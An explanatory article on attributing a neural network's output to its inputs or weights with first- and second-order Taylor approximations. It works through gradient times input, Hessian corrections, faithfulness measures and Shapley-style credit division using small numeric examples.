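# Linear and quadratic local approximations for attributing a neural network's output to its inputs or parameters

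## What is a local approximation of a network's output?

A local approximation of a neural network is a simpler function, usually linear or quadratic, that closely matches the network's output near one chosen point. Researchers use them mostly for attribution, which means working out how much each part of the input or network contributed to a particular output. A radiologist whose software reports a likely tumour may want to know which region of the scan led to that result. An engineer who wants a smaller network may want to know which weights she can delete without harm. Either could delete regions or weights one at a time and rerun the network after each deletion, but this takes a very long time for a large network. A local approximation estimates the effects of these deletions from a few calculations at a single point.

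A network is a function f(x, w). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The weights w are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. The network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, the layers would combine into a single linear function, and there would be nothing to approximate. A classifier produces one score per class, but an attribution explains only one score, usually that of the predicted class. From here on, f refers to that score.

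Attribution methods differ in what they attribute the output to. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) allow attribution to input features, training examples or the model's parameters. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the research communities working on inputs, training data and internal components mostly use the same tools, including gradients and linear approximations. In the calculus below, x can stand for the inputs, internal activations or weights, because each is a vector and we can differentiate f with respect to it. Training examples are harder to handle, since deleting one affects the output only if the model is retrained.

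### Baselines, ablation and the linear estimate

To say that a feature contributed something, one has to say compared with what. The baseline is the reference value that stands for the feature's absence, and ablation means replacing a feature, activation or weight with its baseline value and running the network again. If b is the vector of baseline values, the quantity to estimate and divide up is the drop:

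f(x) − f(b)

A positive drop means that the move to the baseline lowers the output, so whatever moved had been holding the output up.

The baseline is usually zero for weights, but the choice is much less obvious for pixels. Mucsányi and colleagues mention filling a patch with black, grey or even pink, or reconstructing it from its surroundings; pasting in part of a dog picture changes the question to why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog". They also point out that with a black baseline, the black pixels of a black camera already match it, so they can receive no credit for the answer "camera". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which f multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed, so both can be credited with the drop of 1. Against (1, 0), only the second has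 changed, so it gets all the credit. These attributions answer different questions, so neither is wrong.

The linear approximation starts from the gradient g, the vector of partial derivatives of f. Its entry for feature i is the slope of the output as that feature alone changes. The point at which one takes the derivatives is the expansion point, here the input x itself. For a small step h, the first-order Taylor approximation is

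f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + g·h

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Now let D = x − b, the input minus the baseline. Travelling from the input to the baseline is the step h = −D, which gives f(b) ≈ f(x) − g·D, and therefore

f(x) − f(b) ≈ g·D

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per feature, so each term serves as that feature's attribution. When the baseline is zero, D equals x and each term is the feature's value multiplied by its derivative. This attribution is called gradient times input. The gradient alone measures how much the output changes per unit of change in a feature, so a feature with a large gradient may still have contributed almost nothing if its displacement from the baseline is tiny.

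### The second-order term and its minus sign

The linear estimate assumes that the slopes at x persist all the way to the baseline. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how they change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j moves. Diagonal entries hold each feature's own curvature, and the others hold interactions, the parts of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. The second-order Taylor approximation is

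f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + g·h + ½ h'Hh

where h' is h written as a row, so that h'Hh is a single number. Substituting h = −D flips the sign of the linear term. The quadratic term contains h twice, so its two minus signs cancel:

f(b) ≈ f(x) − g·D + ½ D'HD

Rearranging for the drop gives the quadratic estimate:

f(x) − f(b) ≈ g·D − ½ D'HD

The minus sign before the quadratic term is easy to get wrong, but a one-variable example shows why it is needed. For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with baseline 0, D is 3 and the true drop is 9. The derivative at 3 is 6, so the linear estimate is 6 × 3 = 18. This is too large because the slope shrinks steadily from 6 at x = 3 to 0 at the baseline, averaging 3, while the linear estimate uses 6 for the whole distance. The second derivative is 2, so the quadratic term is ½ × 3 × 2 × 3 = 9. Subtracting it from 18 gives the correct drop of 9, whereas adding it would give 27.

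The sign of the quadratic term depends on the point of expansion. If the same function is expanded at the baseline to estimate its value at the input, the slope and the linear estimate are both 0, and the quadratic term is added, which again gives 9. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient times input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin. This wording is loose, because their formula takes the derivative at x and uses the origin as the baseline. In this example, the linear estimates from expanding at x and at the origin differ by 18.

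The literature on pruning, the removal of weights to shrink a network, uses the opposite sign convention. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the effect of deleting one weight w as −w(dL/dw) + (w²/2)(d²L/dw²), where L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) does the same for whole neurons. Both subtract the loss before removal from the loss after it, so the approximation is the same as for the drop but with every sign reversed.

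The quadratic estimate is exact for x² because the function is quadratic. Functions that are not quadratic generally leave a remainder, the difference between the true output and its approximation. Neither formula guarantees that the baseline is close enough to x for this remainder to be small. If all the other operations in a ReLU network are linear, its Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

### What the estimates cost

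A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Ablating them one at a time takes 150,528 runs of the network, plus the original run. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient, which contains the slope for every input. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) uses a Taylor expansion for weights for the same reason, since an exact measurement would require evaluating a separate network for each removed parameter.

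The full Hessian is much harder to store than the gradient. For an image with 150,528 input values, it has 150,528² entries, or about 23 billion. At four bytes per entry, the Hessian takes about 90 gigabytes, while the gradient takes 0.6 megabytes.

But the quadratic estimate never needs H by itself. It needs HD, the Hessian multiplied by one vector, and there is a way to get such a Hessian-vector product without ever forming the matrix. For any fixed vector v,

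Hv = gradient of (g·v)

One computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number. With f(x) = x² and v = 3, the gradient is 2x, the product is 6x and its derivative is 6, which equals the second derivative, 2, times 3. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) does this in a few lines of code, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, credits a version of the technique to Pearlmutter in 1994. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists four ways to combine forward and backward passes for the two differentiations. One of them, forward both times, loses the advantage because it needs a separate pass for every input.

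*Rod Flow* (2026) estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes roughly twice the compute of a gradient with forward-over-reverse differentiation, and that memory grows only linearly with the number of parameters. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) uses a more conservative bound, typically five times the compute of a gradient, for methods that use only backward passes. Both multiples are small and do not grow with the size of the image.

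One product of H with D gives the quadratic estimate for moving the whole input to its baseline. But estimating what happens when each pixel moves alone requires the diagonal entries of H, and multiplying H by a vector that picks out a single pixel returns only that pixel's column. Getting all the diagonal entries this way takes 150,528 products. Plain ablation takes less compute than that and is exact.

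### What makes an explanation good

Most researchers would put faithfulness first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. In practice that means checking how well the explanation predicts what the network does when someone changes its inputs or parts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a number called infidelity. Choose a distribution of changes I to subtract from the input, let φ be the explanation's score per unit of each feature, and average

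(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term in square brackets is the drop, with the sign convention used above. If φ is the gradient, the whole expression is the squared remainder of the linear approximation. For x² at 3, with the single change I = 3, the expression equals (18 − 9)² = 81.

Other measures of faithfulness exist, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two for explanations that pick out a few important words. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only those words remain (less is better), and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those words are removed (more is better). Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.6 if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and adds 0.4 if it contains "refund". A review with all three words scores 1. The explanation "awful" does better than "refund" on sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.4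 rather than 0.6. It does worse on comprehensiveness, because deleting "awful" changes nothing while "dreadful" remains, whereas deleting "refund" lowers the score by 0.4. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and conclude that choosing a measure is a substantive decision that needs its own justification. Sarpong and Commey discuss a further weakness of ablation tests. An image with a grey hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the feature is gone.

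Completeness is a weaker requirement, that the scores sum to f(x) − f(b). The linear estimate fails it for x², where it gives a total of 18 but the output drops by 9. Yeh and colleagues show that completeness is equivalent to zero infidelity for a single change, moving the whole input to its baseline. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic but rather weak evidence of anything else, since a method that assigned the entire drop to one randomly chosen pixel would satisfy it.

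People also want explanations to be stable, so that two nearly identical images with nearly identical scores get similar heatmaps. Yeh and colleagues measure this by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a given radius of the input. For a smooth function, a small input shift δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so the same curvature that makes the linear estimate inaccurate also makes gradient explanations unstable. Stability alone does not make an explanation useful, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but gives no information about the network. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, in moderation, often improved both stability and faithfulness.

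The remaining requirement is that a person can understand the explanation, which conflicts sharply with faithfulness. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two extremes: the full network is a perfectly accurate explanation of itself that nobody can follow, while a single linear function for all inputs is easy to follow but wrong. Even a local linear explanation of the image above has 150,528 scores, which is why people look at heatmaps instead of numbers. The quadratic explanation has more than 11 billion distinct second-order coefficients, which someone has to summarize before a person can use them. An explanation that is easy to read can also mislead. A heatmap that highlights the animal looks right to a viewer even if the network relied on the grass behind it.

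This conflict matters legally in consumer credit. Shanklin and colleagues explain that American lenders who turn down an applicant must send a notice listing the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the decision. The notice must also be short. If the model refused the loan because of a particular combination of income and debt, a list of separate reasons has no obvious place for that combination.

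## When does gradient times input give the right answer?

Gradient times input began as a way to get clearer heatmaps. Researchers had been colouring each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value improved the picture substantially. They also identified the product as the first-order Taylor estimate for a zero baseline, but they used it mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. In one of their tests, a network had to recognise DNA sequences that contained two particular patterns. In one plotted example, which they chose themselves, gradient times input missed one of the two patterns while DeepLIFT found both.

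The scores add up to g·x, so they sum to the difference f(x) − f(0) only when the remainder is zero. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that treating the scores as a breakdown of f(x) ignores f(0) as well as the remainder.

### Linear functions

For a linear function f(x) = w·x + c, the derivative with respect to feature i is the constant wᵢ, so the feature's score is wᵢxᵢ and the remainder is always zero. Setting any group of features to zero lowers the output by the sum of their scores, and the constant c cancels. The scores are therefore right for single features, pairs and the whole input.

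Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. She puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. From the gradient, 1.05 and 10, she can see where to put her next dollar. From gradient times input, $105,000 and $10,000, she can see where her $115,000 came from. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second product, but its own total requires $10,000.)

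Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-n as the property that the scores of any n features sum to the drop in the output when those n are removed together. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. They prove that gradient times input has the property for every n only if the network is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The same is true of the four other methods they study, including ablation of one feature at a time. With d features, the d scores would have to match the drops from removing 2ᵈ − 1 different groups.

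### ReLU networks without biases

In most networks each neuron adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum before applying the nonlinearity. Suppose a ReLU network has no biases, and multiply its input by a positive number k. Every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor k. Since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z), the neurons' outputs grow by the same factor, and so on up to the final score:

f(kx) = k f(x)

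Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree 1. Now differentiate both sides with respect to k. The left side becomes g(kx)·x, where g(kx) is the gradient at the point kx, and the right side becomes f(x). Setting k = 1 gives

g·x = f(x)

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states for ReLU networks. A network without biases outputs zero when its input is zero, so f(x) is also the drop, and the scores satisfy completeness. The only exceptions are inputs where some ReLU receives exactly zero, since the gradient may not exist there. For a homogeneous function of degree p, the same steps give g·x = p f(x). The function x² has degree 2, which is why its estimate in the previous section was 18, twice the true drop of 9.

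Multiplying x by k also leaves the same ReLUs switched on, so the gradient is the same all along the straight line from x towards zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along that line, therefore gives the same scores as using the gradient at x alone. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this and check it on three image classifiers that they trained with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

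| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference between the two methods, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the average numerically. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. The proof also covers max-pooling and average-pooling layers, but not a language model's attention layers, which multiply activations together, or the softmax that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

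### What biases change

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the formula to networks with biases by treating each bias as an extra input. Scaling the inputs and biases together scales the output, so Euler's theorem applies to the longer list:

f(x) = g·x + β(x)

Here β(x) is the biases' share, the sum of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. The error in the total then follows by subtraction:

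g·x − [f(x) − f(0)] = f(0) − β(x)

The scores sum to the drop in output when the input goes from x to zero only if the biases contribute as much at x as they do at zero. They often don't, because different ReLUs are on at the two points. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of ReLU(x − 10), whose bias is −10. Raising x from 9.9 to 10.1 raises the output from 0 to only 0.1, but the score jumps from 0 to 10.1 because the derivative goes from 0 to 1. The bias contributes the remaining −10.

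Many networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using averages recorded during training. These shifts also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, still uses gradient times input, arranging it in a matrix with one row per class and one extra column for the biases, so that each row sums exactly to that class's score. Armenta does not claim that the entries are good attributions.

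### A correct sum with a wrong score

For f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the point (3, 1), the output is 2, the derivatives are 1 and −1, and the scores are 3 and −1. The scores sum to the output, by Euler's theorem, because f has no biases. But the score for x₁ is larger than the output.

| Features set to zero | Actual drop | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 2 |

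As x₁ falls from 3 with x₂ held at 1, the output falls until x₁ reaches 1. Below that, the ReLU is off and the output stays at zero, while the linear estimate keeps falling, to −1 at x₁ = 0. When both features shrink in proportion, x₁ stays larger than x₂, so the ReLU stays on and the estimate is exact. No pair of scores can match all three rows, because the separate drops of 2 and −1 add up to 1, but the joint drop is 2.

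DeepLIFT has the same problem here. Its basic rule for nonlinearities, Rescale, also gives 3 and −1 with a baseline of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje illustrate the problem with min(x₁, x₂), written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 1, and both Rescale and gradient times input give all the credit to x₂, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

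How much this matters depends on how nonlinear the network is. For each input, Ancona and colleagues removed a hundred random groups of features of each size and measured how well each group's summed scores correlated with the resulting drop in the output. For a very shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size, because each word contributed more or less independently of the others. For Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution. Correlation is also a lenient test, because scores that were all twice as large as they should be would still correlate perfectly with the drops.

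### Saturation

A network's output can also rise and then level off before it reaches x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Gradient times input gives the wrong answer for a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Changing x from 2 to a baseline of 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero. Quadratic and higher-order estimates are also zero, because all the higher derivatives at x = 2 are zero and don't depend on the slope between 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say this violates an axiom they call Sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

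For this function, the terms of the formula with biases still sum to the output, but only because the formula attributes the whole output to the constant 1 at the front. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as an advantage, since the result does not depend on a baseline. But the result does little to explain why the output rose when x went from 0 to 2.

When a network saturates, gradient times input can correctly predict the effect of removing either of two features alone but miss the effect of removing both. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at the point (1, 1). Both scores are zero. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so each score is accurate. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating features one at a time would also miss this joint effect.

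*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a 2017 post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes an Inception image classifier that labeled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The gradient-times-input scores for that probability summed to 0.000046, and the heatmap highlighted pixels below a bridge that had no obvious connection with the boat. The post also plots the probability for copies of the photograph dimmed in steps down to black. Nearly all of the rise in probability happened at low brightness, and the curve was flat above about 20% of the original brightness.

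Much of the shortfall comes from the softmax at the end of the network. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.000039 here, so the softmax shrinks the gradient roughly 25,000-fold. Dividing the published sum by p(1 − p) gives about 1.2, which is the sum one would get by attributing the fireboat score minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggested in 2016 attributing the score before the final softmax or sigmoid for this reason. This avoids the flattening in the last step, but neurons earlier in the network can still saturate.

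### The axiomatic result of 2025

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that a wide class of methods is equal to gradient times input plus a remainder. A method belongs to the class if it meets three axioms:

- Completeness, for a fixed baseline b.
- Sensitivity, in a different sense from the one above: a feature that never affects the output always scores zero.
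- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

The argument starts by splitting f into its Taylor parts at x, namely a constant, one linear term per feature and a remainder function R. By linearity, the method must score each part separately and add the results. The constant depends on no feature and contributes nothing. The linear term for feature i depends on that feature alone, so the other features score zero for it, and completeness forces the score of feature i to be gᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). In total, then,

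score of feature i = gᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) + (its score for R)

With a zero baseline, the first part is gradient times input. For x² at 3, this is 6 × 3 = 18. R is (z − 3)², which is 0 at the input and 9 at the baseline, so the second part, R's score, is 0 − 9 = −9. The two parts add up to the correct answer, 9. The second part can therefore be as large in magnitude as the answer.

To bound it, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add two conditions. All inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the method must be Lipschitz, which here means that changing f by at most ε everywhere changes the list of scores by at most Lε in length, for some fixed L. The length of the second part is then at most

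L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of features and M is the greatest amount by which the Hessian can stretch a vector of length 1 anywhere in the input range. If f is linear, M is zero and the method must agree exactly with gradient times input. For the colour image of the previous section, d/2 is 75,264, so the bound is informative only when L or M is very small.

The theorem requires f to be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks because of their kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose rounding off the kinks slightly, applying the theorem and then letting the rounding shrink to zero. But a sharper bend has a larger second derivative, so M grows without limit as the rounding shrinks, and the bound becomes useless. The Lipschitz condition is also stricter than it looks. Integrated gradients fails it despite satisfying the three axioms, so the bound doesn't cover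 that method. For example, the function 0.01 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01 in size, yet at (1, 1) with a zero baseline integrated gradients gives scores of 100 and −100, and changing the constants can make this mismatch arbitrarily large. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that the known faults of gradient times input may carry over to every method that meets the axioms, but the theorem gives rather weak support for that in ReLU networks.

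### When other methods reduce to gradient times input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues proved that this is the same as gradient times input, except that for a neuron applying the nonlinearity s to its weighted sum z, LRP uses the ratio s(z)/z in place of the derivative s′(z).

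For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input equals the derivative, because both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. LRP therefore gives exactly the gradient-times-input scores whenever all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases, provided that the divisions include the bias terms and the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero is negligible. With other nonlinearities, the two methods differ. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when z is close to zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful results with sigmoids.

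DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the average slope between the baseline and the input, [s(z) − s(z₀)]/(z − z₀), where z₀ is the neuron's weighted sum at the baseline. With a zero baseline, no biases and a nonlinearity that passes through the origin, every z₀ is zero and the rule is equivalent to LRP. If the nonlinearities are also ReLUs, both methods equal gradient times input. With biases, DeepLIFT and gradient times input can differ. In the saturated example, z goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so the average slope is one half and DeepLIFT gives x the full score of 1, while gradient times input gives it 0.

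In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients all give the same scores for a zero baseline. Getting matching heatmaps from all four therefore checks the code but adds no evidence that the heatmap is right.

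## What does a second-order term add, and which feature gets the credit?

Linear scores can be right for removing one feature but wrong for removing two, and a second-order term can correct this error. Take f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), with a baseline of zero. The output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for x₂. Each score is right for a single removal, because setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. But the scores sum to 12, while removing both features lowers the output by only 6.

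The Hessian corrects this. Its diagonal entries are zero, since the output is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed, and its two off-diagonal entries are 1. So D'HD is 2 × (2 × 3) = 12, and subtracting half of it, 6, removes the double counting from the linear estimate.

| Features set to zero | Actual drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
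| x₂ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6 | 12 | 6 |

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) distinguishes this kind of interaction, which is a property of the model, from correlation between the inputs, which is a property of the data. Whether two words tend to occur together therefore doesn't determine whether they interact in the model.

### Features that can replace each other

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the output, because the other words are still French, but replacing all of them changes it completely. They point out that parts of a language model can be redundant in the same way. Some models have several attention heads that copy a name into the answer, plus backup heads that seem to do so only when the main ones don't.

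A small example is f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1). If each feature is 0 or 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. The derivatives, 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, are zero at (1, 1), so both linear scores are zero. These scores are correct for removing either feature alone, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are −1, so D'HD is −2, and the quadratic estimate of the drop is 0 − ½ × (−2) = 1, which is exact.

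The quadratic estimate detects redundancy only if it affects the curvature at the expansion point. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) from the previous section has the same outputs as this one for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but it is flat around (1, 1), so the quadratic estimate there predicts no change when both inputs are set to 0, even though the output drops from 1 to 0.

### Three features at once

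For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), all three first derivatives are 1, so the linear estimate of the drop from setting all three inputs to 0 is 3. The true drop is 1. Each of the three pairs has a cross derivative of 1, so the second-order term subtracts 3 and the quadratic estimate is 0. This is closer to the true drop than the linear estimate but still too low by 1, which the third-order term would add.

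The quadratic estimate is still exact for removing any one or two of the three features. It starts to fail when more than two features of a product are removed together, and the error grows quickly as more are removed. For a product of five features, all equal to 1, the linear estimate of the drop from removing all five is 5, and the quadratic estimate is 5 − 10 = −5. The true drop is again 1, so the quadratic estimate has the larger error.

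### Splitting the estimate into terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, separate the Hessian's diagonal from the rest. They work with the change from input to baseline, f(b) − f(x), so their signs are the reverse of the ones used here. For the drop, their decomposition is

f(x) − f(b) ≈ Σ gᵢDᵢ − ½ Σ HᵢᵢDᵢ² − Σ HᵢⱼDᵢDⱼ

where the last sum includes each pair once. (The ½ disappears there because Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ are equal.) The first sum holds the first-order terms. The second holds the second-order independent terms, which come from each feature's own curvature, like the 9 subtracted from 18 for x² at 3. The third holds the second-order interactive terms.

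The first two kinds of term each involve a single feature, so that feature gets the credit. For an interactive term, Deng and colleagues require only that the whole term be credited to the two features involved. They don't specify each feature's share, and say that the right division depends on the case.

The sign and size of an interactive term depend on the expansion point. Expanding the product at the input (2, 3) gives a term of −6, which corrects for double counting. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands at the baseline instead, where the gradient is zero and the whole output comes from an interactive term of +6. The two papers therefore give different but correct accounts of the same ablation score. The score of 6 for x₁ is entirely first-order when the expansion is at the input, and entirely interaction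 when it is at the baseline.

The baseline version is easier to read, since features that need each other get a positive interaction and redundant features get a negative one. It also has a meaning that doesn't depend on derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that if one adds up every Taylor term, of any order, that involves exactly x₁ and x₂, the result is

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

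with the other features held at their baselines. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. Four runs of the network are enough to measure it for one pair. It is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 for the product and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant pair. It depends on the baseline, as everything else here does: measured from (1, 1) instead of zero, the product's interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

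### Dividing the credit

Someone who wants one score per feature has to divide the interaction between the features. In the product example, dividing the Hessian term equally subtracts 3 from each linear score of 6, leaving 3 and 3. These are the Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on one at a time from the baseline. In the product example, the first feature switched on adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each averages 3. In the redundancy example, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each averages ½.

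The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which is 2ᵈ runs for d features. If f is quadratic, there is a much cheaper way. Dividing every interactive term equally gives feature i the score

gᵢDᵢ − ½Dᵢ(HD)ᵢ

and for a quadratic f this is exactly its Shapley value. One Hessian-vector product, HD, is enough for all the features. Divided scores are therefore much cheaper than the pair scores themselves, which require the separate entries of H. For other functions the two can differ: in the three-way product, the formula gives every feature 1 − 1 = 0, while the Shapley values are ⅓ each.

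Deng and colleagues use a room classifier to show how much the method of dividing credit matters. Its score for "study room" is 3 if there is a book, plus 2 if there are also a desk and a lamp, so the output is 5 when all three are present.

| Object | Score from removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 3⅔ |
| Desk | 2 | ⅔ |
| Lamp | 2 | ⅔ |
| Sum | 9 | 5 |

Removing one object at a time credits the full joint effect of 2 to each of the three objects, so it counts that effect three times. Deng and colleagues consider this a fault. They propose that each independent effect should go entirely to its own feature, and that each interaction should be divided entirely among the features involved in it, with none going to other features. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all meet both requirements.

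These principles permit very different answers. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, but integrated gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓ because it divides each term in proportion to the features' exponents. The Rescale rule gave x₂ all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1), which the principles also allow because x₂ participates in the interaction.

Dividing the credit also makes the scores worse at predicting the effect of removing a single feature. In the product example, x₁ gets a score of 3, but removing it lowers the output by 6. For removing x₁, x₂ and both, the scores 3 and 3 are wrong by 3, 3 and 0, while the scores 6 and 6 are wrong by 0, 0 and 6. The total error is 6 in each case, and no other pair of scores has a lower total.

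*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for products of more features, all equal to 1. Removing any group of features lowers the output by 1, so the scores in every group would have to sum to 1, which is impossible. The paper calculates the smallest possible total error for products of 2 to 20 features and conjectures from a fitted curve that this error grows exponentially. The curve gives a total of about 185,000 for 20 features. That total covers over a million groups, so the average error is only about 0.18, compared with 0.33 for two features. But the best scores for 20 features are only about 0.1 each, even though removing any single feature lowers the output by 1.

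Assigning scores to groups of features solves the problem. If the pair in the product example has a single score of 6, which is lost when either member is removed, the score correctly predicts the effect of all three removals. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m such groups. Their proof assumes that we already know which features belong together, and finding this out is the difficult part for a real network.

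Divided credit can also mislead a reader about a feature. In an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. But masking "never" alone turns the rating negative. The positive effect comes from the two words together, which a score for the pair would show directly.

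*Shapley Sets* (2023) similarly argues for giving one score to each set of features that cannot be separated. In a test on synthetic functions of seven features, its set scores had no error, while ordinary Shapley values did. However, the test defined the correct answer as the value of each whole set, so any method that divided that value among features was bound to do worse.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

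Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the random orders of the Shapley value but report interactions separately. The user first chooses the largest group size to report. If this is two, each feature's own score is the change in output when it is switched on alone, starting from the baseline:

f(i) − f(nothing)

The score of a pair i, j is the average, over all orders, of

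f(T, i, j) − f(T, i) − f(T, j) + f(T)

where T is the set of features that arrive before both i and j, and f(T) is the output with only those features switched on. This is a second derivative with whole steps in place of tiny ones. It is zero when i adds the same amount whether or not j is there. If the largest group size is one, the same construction gives the ordinary Shapley value.

The single and pair scores together always add up to f(x) − f(b), so the index satisfies completeness.

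| Function | Each feature alone | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
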